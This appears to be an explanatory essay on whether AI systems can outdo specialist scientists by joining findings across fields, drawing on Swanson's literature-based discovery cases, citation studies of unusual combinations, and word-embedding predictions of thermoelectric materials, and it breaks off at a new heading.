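# Can AI models exceed specialist scientists by combining knowledge across fields?

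## Why specialists leave connections unmade, and what it would mean to exceed them

Because scientists specialise, two published findings that together answer a question can be in literatures that no one person reads. A large language model, a program trained on a very large collection of text to predict text, can learn from both. The question is whether such a model can combine findings from different fields to reach correct conclusions, and so do better than any single scientist whose writing it learned from.

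In an invented example of such a connection, corrosion engineers publish a paper reporting that a common coating on steel water pipes fails early in the presence of a certain salt. Soil scientists publish another, reporting that a popular fertiliser washes that salt into the groundwater. Together, the findings imply that coated pipes under fertilised fields should fail early, and a water company could check this by digging up a few. But the engineers do not read soil journals, the soil scientists have no interest in pipes, and neither paper cites the other.

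Both groups are specialists, meaning scientists whose working knowledge covers one field or part of one. Drawing the conclusion about the pipes takes cross-field integration, which means reaching a conclusion that needs facts or methods from two or more fields. Until somebody states that conclusion in print, it is undiscovered public knowledge, because it follows from findings that are already published. Don Swanson coined that phrase in 1986 while searching for unnoticed links between medical literatures. Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues use it more loosely in an essay for the OECD, and include papers that nobody alive has read.

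### The burden of knowledge

The usual explanation for why scientists specialize so narrowly comes from economics. *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (Jones, 2008) starts from the fact that people are born knowing nothing and must study to reach the frontier of a field, which gets further away as knowledge accumulates. Each generation can respond by studying longer, which leaves fewer working years, or by learning a narrower area, which makes them depend on colleagues. Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor helped him develop it, but neither really knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and according to an account Jones quotes, he was probably the only person in the world who did.

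Jones looked for the pattern in 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with an upward trend in all 36 technological categories. To measure specialisation, he tracked how often people who patented alone switched to a different technological class on their next patent, and that probability fell by about 6 per cent a decade. He excluded teams because a team can change fields by changing members. Age at first patent rose by 0.66 years a decade. The age figure is the weakest because patents don't list birth dates. Jones took the dates from a public-records website, which gave a unique match for 56,281 of 224,152 inventors, and the matched inventors are not a random sample.

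Jones also compared fields. In fields where patents build, directly or indirectly, on more earlier patents, teams are bigger and lone inventors switch patent classes less often, but the average age at first patent hardly differs. It is about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories, including furniture and nuclear technology. In Jones's model, this is because people choosing a career will not train much longer for one field than for another with the same expected income, so they specialize more narrowly when a field has more to learn.

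Patent holders are only some of the people who do research, and data on papers give a more mixed picture. The preprint *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) uses a sample of 47,959 articles from six fields. Between 2010 and 2022, team size grew by an estimated 37.3 per cent, while the topics within a single paper became slightly more similar. The range of work that papers cite held steady or widened a little. Established authors, judged by their earlier publications, showed no clear narrowing or broadening, and paper topics showed no systematic break with earlier trends once generative AI came into wide use. Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur* reports that researchers with less than half of their papers in any single field fell from 55 per cent of the total in the 1960s to under 40 per cent later. However, *Increasing trend of scientists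 to switch between topics* finds that scientists change topics more than they used to, though a topic is smaller than a field. It seems safe to say that scientists are narrow compared with science as a whole, but it is less clear whether they are still getting narrower.

Collaboration offsets much of this. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* points out that a team can draw ideas from any area in which one member specialises, however narrow each member is. But Hoff and Mazor knew which skill they lacked, whereas in the pipe example nobody can see that anything is missing, so no engineer looks for a soil scientist.

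### Unusual combinations and highly cited papers

If specialisation leaves useful connections unmade, papers that do make unusual connections ought to stand out. Uzzi and colleagues (2013) tested this on 17.9 million papers in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*. For every pair of references in a paper's bibliography, they recorded the two journals cited, then counted how often that pair of journals occurred across all the papers of that year. They then shuffled the citations at random, keeping each paper's citation totals the same, and counted again. Each pair's z score is its real count minus its average shuffled count, divided by the standard deviation of the shuffled counts. A negative score means that scientists cite the two journals together less often than chance would predict. In 1980, *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

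Each paper then gets a median z score, which measures how conventional the bulk of its sources are, and a 10th-percentile score, which shows whether it has an unusual fringe. Uzzi and colleagues called a paper a hit if its citations over eight years put it in the top 5 per cent. Of the papers with both a highly conventional bulk and an unusual fringe, 9.11 per cent were hits, compared with 5.82 per cent of those with only the conventional bulk, 5.33 per cent of those with only the unusual fringe, and 2.05 per cent of those with neither. Novel papers without a solid base in familiar work thus did little better than the average rate of 5 per cent. Teams of three or more had an unusual fringe in 49.7 per cent of their papers, compared with 36.1 per cent for solo authors.

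Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, measured surprise against a forecast instead of against chance. Their model uses papers from earlier years to predict which combinations of keywords, and of cited journals, will appear next. It estimates the number of papers with a given combination by multiplying the probability that all its items belong to the same cluster of research by the popularity of each item. A combination counts as surprising if it appears even though the model rated it improbable.

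In an analysis of about 10 million biomedical papers, those with the most surprising mix of cited journals were four times as likely as a random paper to be hits, meaning papers in the top 10 per cent by citations. Papers with surprising keywords were twice as likely to be hits, and papers with both were about five times as likely. Shi and Evans also examined who wrote such papers. Unusual careers and unusual mixes of team members were associated with somewhat more hits, but the best predictor was what they call an expedition, in which scientists publish far from their home field, for an audience that works on the problem they are addressing. The most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as random papers to be hits. In patents, where inventors cross boundaries all the time, expeditions made no significant difference.

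These are associations, and Shi and Evans say that the causal question is open. Their data also cover only peer-reviewed papers. An outsider whose idea failed, or whose paper no journal would take, is missing from them, so we can infer little from a high hit rate among published expeditions about the rate among attempted ones. Smalheiser and colleagues say that, other things being equal, the further a hypothesis departs from current knowledge, the less likely it is to be true.

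Citations also don't measure truth. Scientists cite papers for being useful, fashionable or wrong in an interesting way. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* uses forecast citations as a stand-in for impact, but warns that citations vary by field and with social and institutional pressures. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* gives an example of the variation by field. Dutch physics programmes that published more outside physics had fewer raw citations than programmes at the core of the subject, but the gap shrank under relative measures of impact. The studies of unusual combinations therefore give a reason to look for unmade connections, but they cannot show that any particular connection is sound.

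### Facts, methods and judgements

The pipe example joins two facts. Method transfer instead means solving a problem in one field with a technique already established in another. Suppose the corrosion engineers have a good statistical technique for estimating when pipes will fail from patchy maintenance records, and a soil scientist uses it to estimate when a field will run out of a nutrient. She can do this without learning anything about pipes or their coatings. Shi and Evans give a real example, a famous paper by Altschul and others that gave biologists a tool for searching protein and DNA databases by computer. Its mix of cited journals was more surprising than that of 97 per cent of papers, but its mix of biological keywords was more surprising than that of only 15 per cent.

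Combining facts and transferring methods can also go wrong in different ways. Two true findings can lead to a false conclusion. For example, the salt might reach the groundwater but be too dilute to harm a pipe, and the only way to find out is to examine pipes. A transferred method can fail when its assumptions don't hold in the new field, but a scientist can often check them by trying the method on problems whose answers she already knows.

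Specialists also make judgements, such as that a hypothesis is not worth a year's work, that a reported effect is probably an artefact, or that one of two experiments will succeed. Papers imply some of these judgements, but mostly they record what researchers chose to do and what resulted. Most AI systems have learned from the papers. Training a model on explicit judgements would mean asking many specialists the same questions and giving the model their answers. Smalheiser and colleagues wanted such data to rank machine-made hypotheses by how interesting scientists would find them, and reported that no such dataset existed. Researchers have since gathered ratings on a modest scale. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, for example, includes evaluations by 100 research group leaders.

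A model might outperform every expert it imitates by averaging out their independent errors, but to do that it needs several experts' answers to the same question, which journals seldom print. A model trained only on papers may accurately report what corrosion engineers have found but be poor at predicting which of those findings they believe.

### What nobody wrote down

A model that learns from text cannot connect facts that the text leaves out. Papers omit much of the practical knowledge used in laboratories, such as how long to warm a sample or what a culture looks like an hour before it fails. Elicit's *Looking for Hidden Gems in Scientific Literature* (2025), an essay on the search for overlooked connections, calls this tacit knowledge and notes that people acquire it only through training in person. Companies also keep other knowledge private. In the pipe example, the crews who lay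 the pipes may know that the coating survives almost anything if they warm the steel first. A model, or any outsider who had read both papers, would propose the connection without that qualification.

Unpublished negative results do more damage, because they bias the published record. Suppose a water company suspected ten years ago that fertiliser was damaging its pipes, dug up twenty, found them sound and filed the report without publishing it. Everything in print would still support the conclusion, and neither a person nor a machine could find the evidence against it by reading more.

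Published findings are not all reliable either. Only about one per cent of papers are replications, according to Works in Progress, so most findings have never been retested. Combining findings compounds the risk of error. If two findings each have an independent 70 per cent chance of being right, there is only a 49 per cent chance that both are, and even then the conclusion drawn from them may not follow.

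### Four questions for any claimed case

The first test of a claimed case of cross-field integration is whether its pieces came from different fields, in the sense that people who held one piece were unlikely to come across the other. Department names are a poor guide to this. Uzzi and colleagues found that only 40.1 per cent of journal pairs from different disciplines occurred less often than chance would predict in the 1990s, and *Benefits and detriments of interdisciplinarity on early career scientists' performance* gives the example of solid-state physics and materials science, two disciplines that scientists have routinely combined for years.

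The next question is whether anyone had already connected the findings. If an old paper states the conclusion, a model may only have retrieved it, which can be useful but is a different skill from combining findings. A literature search can't establish that nobody had made the connection, since a laboratory may have drawn the conclusion and not yet published it.

The strength of the evidence for a result depends on whether anyone tested it, and how. An expert's view that a hypothesis is plausible is weak evidence, and agreement with later papers is somewhat better. An experiment on cells, a controlled trial in patients and a checked mathematical proof are all more definite, though they establish quite different things.

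The last question is whether the system was compared with one specialist, a panel of specialists who answer separately, or a team spanning the fields whose members can talk to one another. The same performance can exceed one of these and fall short of another. Suppose an exam has 30 questions on corrosion, 30 on soil and 30 that need both subjects.

| Who answers | Corrosion | Soil | Both | Total of 90 |
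|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrosion engineer | 27 | 6 | 6 | 39 |
| Soil scientist | 6 | 27 | 6 | 39 |
| Panel, using the answer of whoever knows the subject | 27 | 27 | 6 | 60 |
| Team whose members can talk | 27 | 27 | 24 | 78 |
| Model that knows both subjects but joins nothing | 25 | 25 | 6 | 56 |
| Model that also joins them | 25 | 25 | 18 | 68 |

The model that doesn't connect the subjects beats each specialist by 17 points, only because it covers more subjects. Anyone who compared it only with individual specialists could mistake that breadth for integration. It loses to the panel, while the model that does connect the subjects beats the panel but loses to the team.

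A team is often the fair comparison, since scientists now do much of their work in teams. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) observes that biomedical publications typically reflect the combined capabilities of a team rather than those of one member. But in the exam, the team is given its questions. In the pipe example, the hard part was suspecting that soil and pipes were related, and until someone did, nobody had a reason to bring an engineer and a soil scientist together. A team's exam score does not measure the ability to propose such a question unprompted. A system that does this is better compared with the scientists who could have asked the question, taking into account how long both findings had been in print.

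## Fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome and magnesium for migraine

Don Swanson, who coined the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge", was a professor of library science, not a physician. He earned a doctorate in theoretical physics at Berkeley in 1952 and worked in scientific laboratories for a decade before becoming a professor at the University of Chicago, according to Gilliam and Wagen in the newsletter FreakTakes. In 1986, along with his general argument that such knowledge exists, he published a medical example he had found by accident, suggesting that dietary fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome.

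In Raynaud's syndrome, cold or stress makes the small arteries of the fingers and toes tighten until the skin goes white and numb. Doctors call it primary when it occurs alone and secondary when it accompanies another disease, often a rheumatic one such as scleroderma. In the mid-1980s, one set of researchers was writing about what goes wrong in these patients, and another about how fish oil affects blood and blood vessels. Swanson noticed that both were discussing blood viscosity, the clumping of platelets and the constriction of blood vessels.

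One was the viscosity, or thickness, of the blood. Raynaud's researchers had reported abnormally high viscosity in patients, and thick blood passes less easily through a narrowed artery. Nutrition researchers had reported that eicosapentaenoic acid, one of the main fatty acids in fish oil, makes blood less viscous.

Another was platelet aggregation, the clumping of the cell fragments that start a clot. Platelets from Raynaud's patients tended to clump too easily. Fish oil makes them clump less, because the body turns the oil's eicosapentaenoic acid into weaker clotting signals than it makes from most other dietary fats.

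The last was vascular reactivity, or how strongly vessels tighten in response to a trigger. The arteries of Raynaud's patients overreact to cold, and fish oil seemed to make vessels constrict less readily. In *Medical literature as a potential source of new knowledge* (1990), Swanson argued in general terms that fish oil produces certain changes in the blood and vessels, and that separate evidence suggested similar changes might benefit people with Raynaud's.

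Each link leaves room for doubt. High blood viscosity could result from the disease or accompany it harmlessly, in which case thinning the blood would not relieve symptoms in the fingers. The oil's effect could also be too small to matter in an artery that has already closed. And the three links are not independent evidence, because fish oil acts on platelets and blood vessels partly through the same chemistry.

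To show that the argument had not been published, Swanson compared 25 articles on fish oil and the blood with 34 on Raynaud's. Neither group cited the other. He also looked for indirect links, such as other papers that cited both groups, and for shared index terms, but found little sign of the connection.

### The ABC model

Swanson's pattern later became known as the ABC model. One literature links A (fish oil) to a bridging term, B (thinner blood), another links B to C (Raynaud's), and none links A to C. *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, a 1996 paper by Swanson and Smalheiser, reviewed ten years of this work and set two conditions for the two literatures. They must be complementary, so that someone who read both could draw a conclusion that neither supports alone. They must also be noninteractive, meaning that neither cites the other and that other papers have seldom or never cited them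 together. If no author has cited both, there is a fair chance that nobody has considered them together.

Small and Garfield (1989), two pioneers of citation analysis, thought that Swanson had searched too narrowly for a connection. In a letter headed *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge*, they suggested that a third group of papers, about the blood, might connect the other two. The chain would then run from A to B1 to B2 to C. They had seen groups of papers that were several citation links apart in one year merge in a later year. For example, research on AIDS merged with research on a human leukaemia virus once scientists had established that a virus causes AIDS.

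If they were right about the blood papers, a blood specialist could have seen both ends of the argument even though researchers at each end ignored the other. Longer chains also allow many more hypotheses. Small and Garfield thought this diversity might be good, but somebody then has to decide which hypotheses deserve a trial.

Even when a pair of literatures meets both conditions, A may have no effect on C. Swanson and Smalheiser write that bringing the literatures together can point out a possible connection that may be worth investigating, but does not prove it. For example, infused arginine, an amino acid, stimulates the release of growth hormone, which raises blood levels of another substance, somatomedin C. Swanson inferred in 1990 that arginine taken by mouth might also raise somatomedin C. This assumed that swallowed arginine would act like infused arginine, but the gut and liver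 can break down much of a swallowed dose before it reaches the rest of the body.

### Eleven links between magnesium and migraine

Swanson found the fish oil connection by luck, then searched for another by trial and error. He would start from a disease, read about the bodily changes that go with it, look for a factor that affects those changes, and check whether anyone had already connected that factor with the disease. Starting from migraine, he arrived at magnesium deficiency.

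He published the medical argument in 1988, using 65 articles on migraine and 63 on magnesium and arranging their conclusions in eleven pairs. He then analysed the literature behind it in *A Second Example of Mutually Isolated Medical Literatures* (1989).

The first pair concerns spreading depression, a wave of reduced electrical activity that moves slowly across the brain's surface. Migraine researchers thought it was involved in the early phase of an attack, and other researchers had found that magnesium can inhibit it. A magnesium deficiency might therefore make an attack more likely.

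Another pair of findings links magnesium to migraine through epilepsy. Researchers had found an association between epilepsy and migraine, and other scientists were using magnesium-deficient rats as a model of epilepsy. This argument is looser than the first because it depends on an association between two human disorders and on the resemblance between a rat's seizures and a person's, neither of which shows that low magnesium causes headaches.

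A third pair concerned drugs that block the entry of calcium into cells. Doctors were already giving these to migraine patients, and magnesium naturally does something similar. Another pair concerned platelets, which clump more readily in people with migraine and less readily in the presence of magnesium.

The eleven links overlap, so they are not eleven independent pieces of evidence. Spreading depression and epilepsy both involve overexcitable brain tissue, and calcium affects nerve cells, platelets and the muscle in blood vessels. Swanson also chose his 128 articles from much larger literatures. Magnesium takes part in so many bodily processes that a determined reader could probably connect it with many diseases. A fair assessment would need to count the contrary findings too.

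Two later medical reviews, *Role of magnesium in the pathogenesis and treatment of migraine* (2009) and *Magnesium in headache* (2011), include two of Swanson's links, spreading depression and excessive platelet clumping, as ways magnesium deficiency may promote migraine. This gives some support to his choice of mechanisms, but agreement about a mechanism is much weaker evidence than a trial in which patients get better.

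### What the trials found

The first trial of fish oil for Raynaud's came from Albany Medical College. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, randomly assigned 32 patients with primary or secondary Raynaud's to fish oil or an olive-oil placebo. The fish-oil group took 12 capsules a day, containing a total of 3.96 grams of eicosapentaenoic acid. The trial was double-blind, so neither the patients nor the people assessing them knew who was taking which oil.

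The researchers exposed patients' hands to cold water and timed the onset of an attack. Fish oil helped patients with primary Raynaud's. At the six-week or twelve-week visit, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack in 5 of the 11 who took it, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. They found no benefit in secondary Raynaud's. The trial was very small, and with at most a dozen secondary patients split between two groups, it could easily have missed a real effect in them.

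In a letter, Swanson (1989) presented the trial as support for his method, relying on an April 1988 abstract whose conclusion, as he quoted it, covered Raynaud's patients in general. In 1996, he and Smalheiser were still calling the case a successful prediction, without mentioning that the benefit had appeared only in patients with the primary form. One small positive trial is not enough to change practice, and fish oil has not become a standard treatment for Raynaud's. Doctors still usually begin with advice on keeping warm, then try drugs such as nifedipine, which relax the arteries.

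Researchers have studied magnesium for migraine much more than fish oil for Raynaud's. *Low brain magnesium in migraine* (1989) reports that magnetic resonance measurements in living patients showed low magnesium during attacks. By 1996, Swanson and Smalheiser could cite more than 12 research groups that had reported either a magnesium deficiency in migraine or a good response to supplements. But they counted only favourable reports, and some of those were about magnesium levels, which an attack could itself lower.

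Two controlled trials of magnesium for migraine from 1996 had conflicting results. Andreas Peikert and colleagues gave 81 patients either 600 milligrams of magnesium a day or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the last four weeks, attack frequency had fallen by 41.6 per cent in the magnesium group and 15.8 per cent in the placebo group. Volker Pfaffenrath and colleagues tested a different magnesium salt and stopped after 69 patients because an interim analysis showed no advantage over placebo, with ten patients responding in each group.

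In *Magnesium and migraines* (2015), Alexander Mauskop, a headache specialist who recommends that every migraine sufferer try magnesium, offers an explanation for the weaker results. In his group's early study, half of the patients had a magnesium deficiency during an attack, and those patients improved dramatically after an infusion. He says oral supplements do less because many people absorb them poorly. Other advocates add that a trial which gives magnesium to everyone will understate the benefit to those who lack it.

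Both explanations are plausible, but the advocates also say that routine blood tests can't identify who is deficient, which makes it hard to run the trial that would settle the matter.

In 2012 the American Academy of Neurology and the American Headache Society rated magnesium "probably effective" for preventing migraine. The Academy later retired that guideline because of safety concerns about butterbur, a herbal remedy the guideline also covered. Magnesium seems to help some patients modestly, which is less than one might expect from eleven links but better than most new medical hypotheses achieve.

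### Whether anyone already knew

Swanson and Smalheiser write that later findings supported the predictions about fish oil and magnesium, but they do not claim that their work prompted either set of trials. They do write that their inferences about arginine led medical researchers to propose a clinical trial.

DiGiacomo and colleagues tried fish oil because its fatty acids, among other effects, improve the response of blood vessels to ischaemia, a shortage of blood supply. Joel Kremer, a member of the group, had been testing fish oil in rheumatoid arthritis since the mid-1980s, and rheumatologists regularly see patients with Raynaud's, so he could have connected the two without searching both literatures. The Albany group may have read Swanson's paper, but it seems more likely that they reached the idea by themselves.

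If so, Swanson's lead was short. His paper appeared in 1986 and the Albany abstract in April 1988, but the Albany group first had to plan the trial, recruit 32 patients and follow them for months. They must have had the idea by some time in 1987, and possibly before Swanson published. Swanson and the specialists may have had the idea at about the same time, and he may have published first because he had no trial to run. The dates fit this account as well as they fit the usual one, in which an outsider saw what the specialists could not.

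Swanson and Smalheiser concede that there is no way to know whether a connection has already occurred to somebody, and they confine their claim to the printed record. They defend this with the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that published knowledge exists independently of what anyone has in mind, so it can have implications unknown to every living person. Defining novelty this way is reasonable for an information scientist. It is less useful for deciding whether Swanson outdid the specialists, because a rheumatologist who had thought of fish oil, and perhaps suggested it to a few patients, would have left no trace in Swanson's data.

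The migraine case has a different weakness, because part of the idea had already been published. Swanson acknowledged that the two literatures were largely isolated from each other, "with a few exceptions". In 1985 the physiologist Burton Altura had published *Calcium antagonist properties of magnesium: implications for antimigraine actions* in the journal *Magnesium*. The title refers to both magnesium and migraine, along with one of the bridging terms. Swanson was not the first to publish the idea, but he gathered many more links and presented them as a case that deserved testing. This was useful because doctors who treat migraine can miss a single article in a specialist journal.

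### How much was method and how much was Swanson

The ABC model describes a connection after someone has found it, but is much less help in choosing one. Platelet clumping and the behaviour of blood vessels feature in both of Swanson's cases, so we could swap the treatments and get two more hypotheses of the same form, fish oil for migraine and magnesium for Raynaud's. The second is not absurd, since Myrdal, Leppert and colleagues published a study of magnesium infusions in women with primary Raynaud's in 1994. But if shared bridging terms support all four pairings, something besides the terms must have led Swanson to the two he published.

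Links can also point in opposite directions. In 1996 Swanson and Smalheiser studied indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug, and Alzheimer's disease. These two literatures did interact, and clinical evidence already suggested that the drug might protect against the disease. But they found an indirect link that nobody seemed to have reported. Indomethacin affects a system of nerve signalling that Alzheimer's damages, which suggested that the drug could make patients' thinking worse. A list of shared terms would show that the drug and the disease were connected, but a reader had to work out that this connection pointed to possible harm.

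Swanson and Smalheiser write that recognising meaningful associations requires a high level of subject expertise, and that the ambiguity of ordinary language in titles and abstracts is a serious obstacle to automation. Their program Arrowsmith therefore gave its user lists of possible links to judge. Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, likewise has an expert review the list of shared terms before any hypothesis is formed. *A graph-based recovery and decomposition of Swanson's hypothesis using semantic predications* (Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues, 2013) describes the original fish oil work as a manual discovery and Swanson's techniques as labour-intensive.

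Swanson, a physicist turned librarian, succeeded at something that needs so much medical expertise partly because he acquired enough of it for the purpose. A person can read 59 articles on two narrow subjects, or even 128, and understand the mechanisms the subjects share without being able to treat a patient. Swanson also had help from specialists. He published the medical arguments in a biomedical journal, and he says that suggestions from its editors and referees improved them.

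His record is also hard to score. Swanson and Smalheiser list seven cases from the first ten years, and in two of them, both on Alzheimer's disease, the literatures already interacted. Several of the seven led to predictions that other researchers later supported. But we can't tell from seven published cases how many pairs of literatures Swanson examined and dropped, or how many equally plausible connections would have failed in a trial, so nobody can say how often such a connection turns out to be true.

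No one compared Swanson with specialists given the same task, either. A direct test would have been to ask rheumatologists in 1985 to list substances worth trying for Raynaud's, then check whether fish oil was on the lists and how high. Instead, we have the reaction to his work. Finn reported in *Program Uncovers Hidden Connections In The Literature* (*The Scientist*) that information scientists had praised it while biomedical researchers were slow to take it up. According to Bekhuis, no one outside Swanson's circle published an attempt to repeat it until 1996, when Michael Gordon and Robert Lindsay recovered the link between Raynaud's and fish oil. Unlike Swanson in 1986, they already knew what they were looking for.

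## Searching the literature by machine, from Arrowsmith to word embeddings

In the 1990s Swanson and Neil Smalheiser wrote a program, Arrowsmith, to automate part of the search Swanson had been doing by trial and error.

Suppose a user wonders whether fish oil has anything to do with Raynaud's syndrome. She searches MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical papers, once for each subject, which gives her two files of titles. The Arrowsmith program then lists every word that occurs in both files, except those on a stoplist of uninformative words. The stoplist had about 5,000 words when Swanson and Smalheiser described the program in 1996. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* (Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu, 2019) reports that it had nearly 9,500 by 2006. The review covers 176 papers on literature-based discovery, the search of published work for conclusions that nobody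 has drawn.

The words that remain are candidate bridging terms. For each one, the program shows the fish oil titles that contain it beside the Raynaud's titles that do. Under "viscosity", the user might see a title about fish oil and blood viscosity next to one about blood viscosity in Raynaud's patients, and decide to read both papers. If the word is "cold", the titles might be about keeping fish oil in cold storage and about cold hands, and she would move on. The Arrowsmith website still offers this search, and now also lists phrases, ranks the terms by relevance, and lets the user restrict the list to categories such as drugs or anatomical regions.

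*A quantitative model for linking two disparate sets of articles in MEDLINE* notes that a single search can produce hundreds if not thousands of shared terms, which is why she needs the ranking. It isn't clear that searching more than titles helps. Thilakaratne and colleagues cite one study in which titles alone worked better than abstracts, and another in which full papers worked better than titles and abstracts.

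### Closed and open discovery

Looking for links between fish oil and Raynaud's is closed discovery, in which the user supplies A and C and the program looks for B. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (2025) describes this as a way to validate a hypothesis, since the user must already suspect that A and C are related. In open discovery, the user supplies only A, and the program looks for B and C. (Swanson and Smalheiser started from the disease and called it C, but the search is the same.) Arrowsmith's open search ranks other literatures by how many intermediate terms they share with the starting literature. Smalheiser's status report, *The Arrowsmith Project* (2005), says he and Swanson emphasised open search at first.

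A corrosion engineer who had never thought about fertiliser would need open discovery to find the link between soil and pipes. Open discovery is much harder because there are so many possible connections. A vocabulary of n concepts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 30,000 concepts make about 450 million. Spending a minute on each pair, day and night, would take about 850 years. Doubling the vocabulary roughly quadruples the number of pairs. This is why Swanson and Smalheiser worried less about the growth of the literature than about the much faster growth of unnoticed connections within it.

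Requiring a bridging term barely narrows the search. Suppose each of the 30,000 concepts has a direct link in print to 300 others, or 1 per cent of the vocabulary, and the links are random. Two concepts with no direct link would share three bridging terms on average (30,000 × 0.01 × 0.01), and about 95 per cent of such pairs, or more than 420 million, would share at least one and so fit the ABC model. Real links cluster within fields, so the true proportion is probably lower, but a program that reports every pair with a bridging term would still be useless.

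Each chain is also less likely to hold than any one of its links. If each link is independently true with probability 0.8, a chain of two links holds with probability 0.64. The probability falls to 0.51 with three links, as in the longer chains that Small and Garfield proposed, and to 0.41 with four.

Several chains between the same A and C can make up for this. With three independent two-link chains, the probability that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.36³, or about 0.95. Swanson's eleven links between magnesium and migraine overlap, so they add less certainty than this calculation suggests.

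### From shared words to relations

A shared word shows that two literatures mention the same thing, but not whether a drug increases or reduces it. Researchers therefore wrote programs that extract relations from sentences. Such a program would split "aspirin inhibits platelet aggregation" into a subject (aspirin), a relation (inhibits) and an object (platelet aggregation).

One of these programs, SemRep, matches phrases in a sentence with concepts in a standard medical vocabulary, looks for a word that signals a relation, and works out which concepts that word connects, as *Broad-coverage biomedical relation extraction with SemRep* explains. That word is often a verb. In a related program for genetics, "block" and "inhibit" indicate inhibition, while "stimulate" and "upregulate" indicate stimulation, according to *Argument-predicate distance as a filter for enhancing precision in extracting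 predications*. By 2012, the US National Library of Medicine had collected about 57.6 million relations that SemRep had extracted from PubMed, the library's index of biomedical papers.

A program that uses relations can tell possible benefit from possible harm. Swanson and Smalheiser had to work this out themselves for indomethacin and Alzheimer's disease. But extraction loses some meaning. In one example for the genetics program, the sentence reports that a gene "might promote" diabetes, but a subject, relation and object alone can't express the "might". Influence Search, one of the tools that Smalheiser and colleagues list, is meant to recover this uncertainty by weighting each relation by how cautiously the papers word it. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* adds that relying on standard vocabularies narrows the search to areas they cover well.

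Cameron and colleagues used extracted relations to reconstruct Swanson's fish oil argument. They divided it into 19 associations, the three that people usually quote and 16 more detailed ones. Their method recovered 14 of the 19, with some human involvement and with background medical knowledge to fill gaps in the papers. However, Thilakaratne and colleagues note that the input was the 65 articles Swanson had cited in his own paper, and doubt that a hand-picked set reflects the complexity of real data. Swanson had already done the hardest part by choosing which papers to put together. The reconstruction shows that a machine can lay out much of such an argument when given the right papers, which is closer to closed discovery than to open discovery.

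### Word embeddings in materials science

Relation extraction requires people to decide which words signal which relations. Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) avoided such rules by using word embeddings in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists.

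Tshitoyan and colleagues collected about 3.3 million abstracts and kept the 1.5 million that dealt with inorganic materials. They used a method called Word2vec to train a small neural network to predict the words that appear near a given word. The network represented each word as 200 numbers, which training adjusted to improve the predictions. Battery materials tend to appear near the same words, such as "cathodes" and "electrochemical", so they ended up with similar numbers. The five materials closest to lithium cobalt oxide, a common battery cathode, were all lithium-ion cathodes, although nobody had programmed any chemistry into the network.

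The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. Calculating it means multiplying the two lists number by number, adding up the results, and dividing by the product of the lists' lengths. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score is 1 when two words' lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With only two numbers per word, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0.

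Tshitoyan and colleagues compared the embeddings of compounds with that of the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn temperature differences into electricity. Some compounds were close to the word even though no abstract in the collection mentioned them alongside it or any other sign of thermoelectric research. For example, a compound of caesium, silver, gallium and selenium appeared near "chalcogenide", "band gap" and "photovoltaic applications", which are also associated with thermoelectrics. These act as bridging terms, but the embedding combines the influence of many such terms, so users don't have to read through a list of them.

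The researchers ranked 7,663 compounds that had never appeared with thermoelectric keywords, then looked up each one's power factor, an important part of how well a thermoelectric works. These values came from quantum-mechanical calculations that were not used in training. The ten highest-ranked compounds averaged 40.8 microwatts per square kelvin per centimetre, compared with 11.5 for all the candidates and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics.

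They also compared the ranking with laboratory measurements for 83 materials. The ranking had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the measured power factors, compared with 0.31 for the calculated ones. This is surprisingly good for a model trained only on abstracts, although the abstracts presumably already described many of these materials as thermoelectrics.

### Testing predictions against later papers

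Tshitoyan and colleagues used time slicing to test whether the method could have predicted discoveries. They gave it only papers from before a certain date and checked its output against later ones. They trained a separate model for each cut-off year from 2001 to 2018 and took each model's 50 highest-ranked unstudied compounds. These were on average eight times as likely as a random unstudied compound to appear in print as thermoelectrics within five years.

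Random compounds are a weak baseline, because any specialist could immediately rule out most of them. Most thermoelectrics need a band gap, a range of energies that electrons in the material cannot have. When the comparison was limited to random compounds with a band gap, the model's advantage fell from eightfold to threefold. Nobody asked thermoelectrics researchers in 2001 for their own lists of 50 compounds, so we don't know whether the model would have beaten them.

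Three of the top five materials from the model with a 2009 cut-off were later reported as good thermoelectrics. One of them, copper gallium telluride, was among the best known by 2019, and the model ranked it in the top five about four years before the first report in 2012. The other two took eight or nine years to appear in print. Nobody had studied the remaining two materials, which contain expensive or toxic elements.

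The researchers searched the wider literature by hand and found that other scientists had already studied 48 of the first 150 predictions from the full collection as thermoelectrics, in papers missing from the collection. This is a good sign for the ranking, because the model identified real candidates without those papers, but it weakens claims of novelty, since almost a third of the apparently new predictions were already known.

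The model also mostly connected closely related fields, such as research on solar cells and research on thermoelectrics. Its performance improved when the researchers removed abstracts unrelated to inorganic materials, and models trained on Wikipedia, which has about ten times as much text, did much worse on analogies from materials science. The model could not rank a material that no abstract had mentioned, a limit that the researchers hoped to overcome, according to Physics World's *text mining could help in the rational design of new materials*.

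### Adding the scientists

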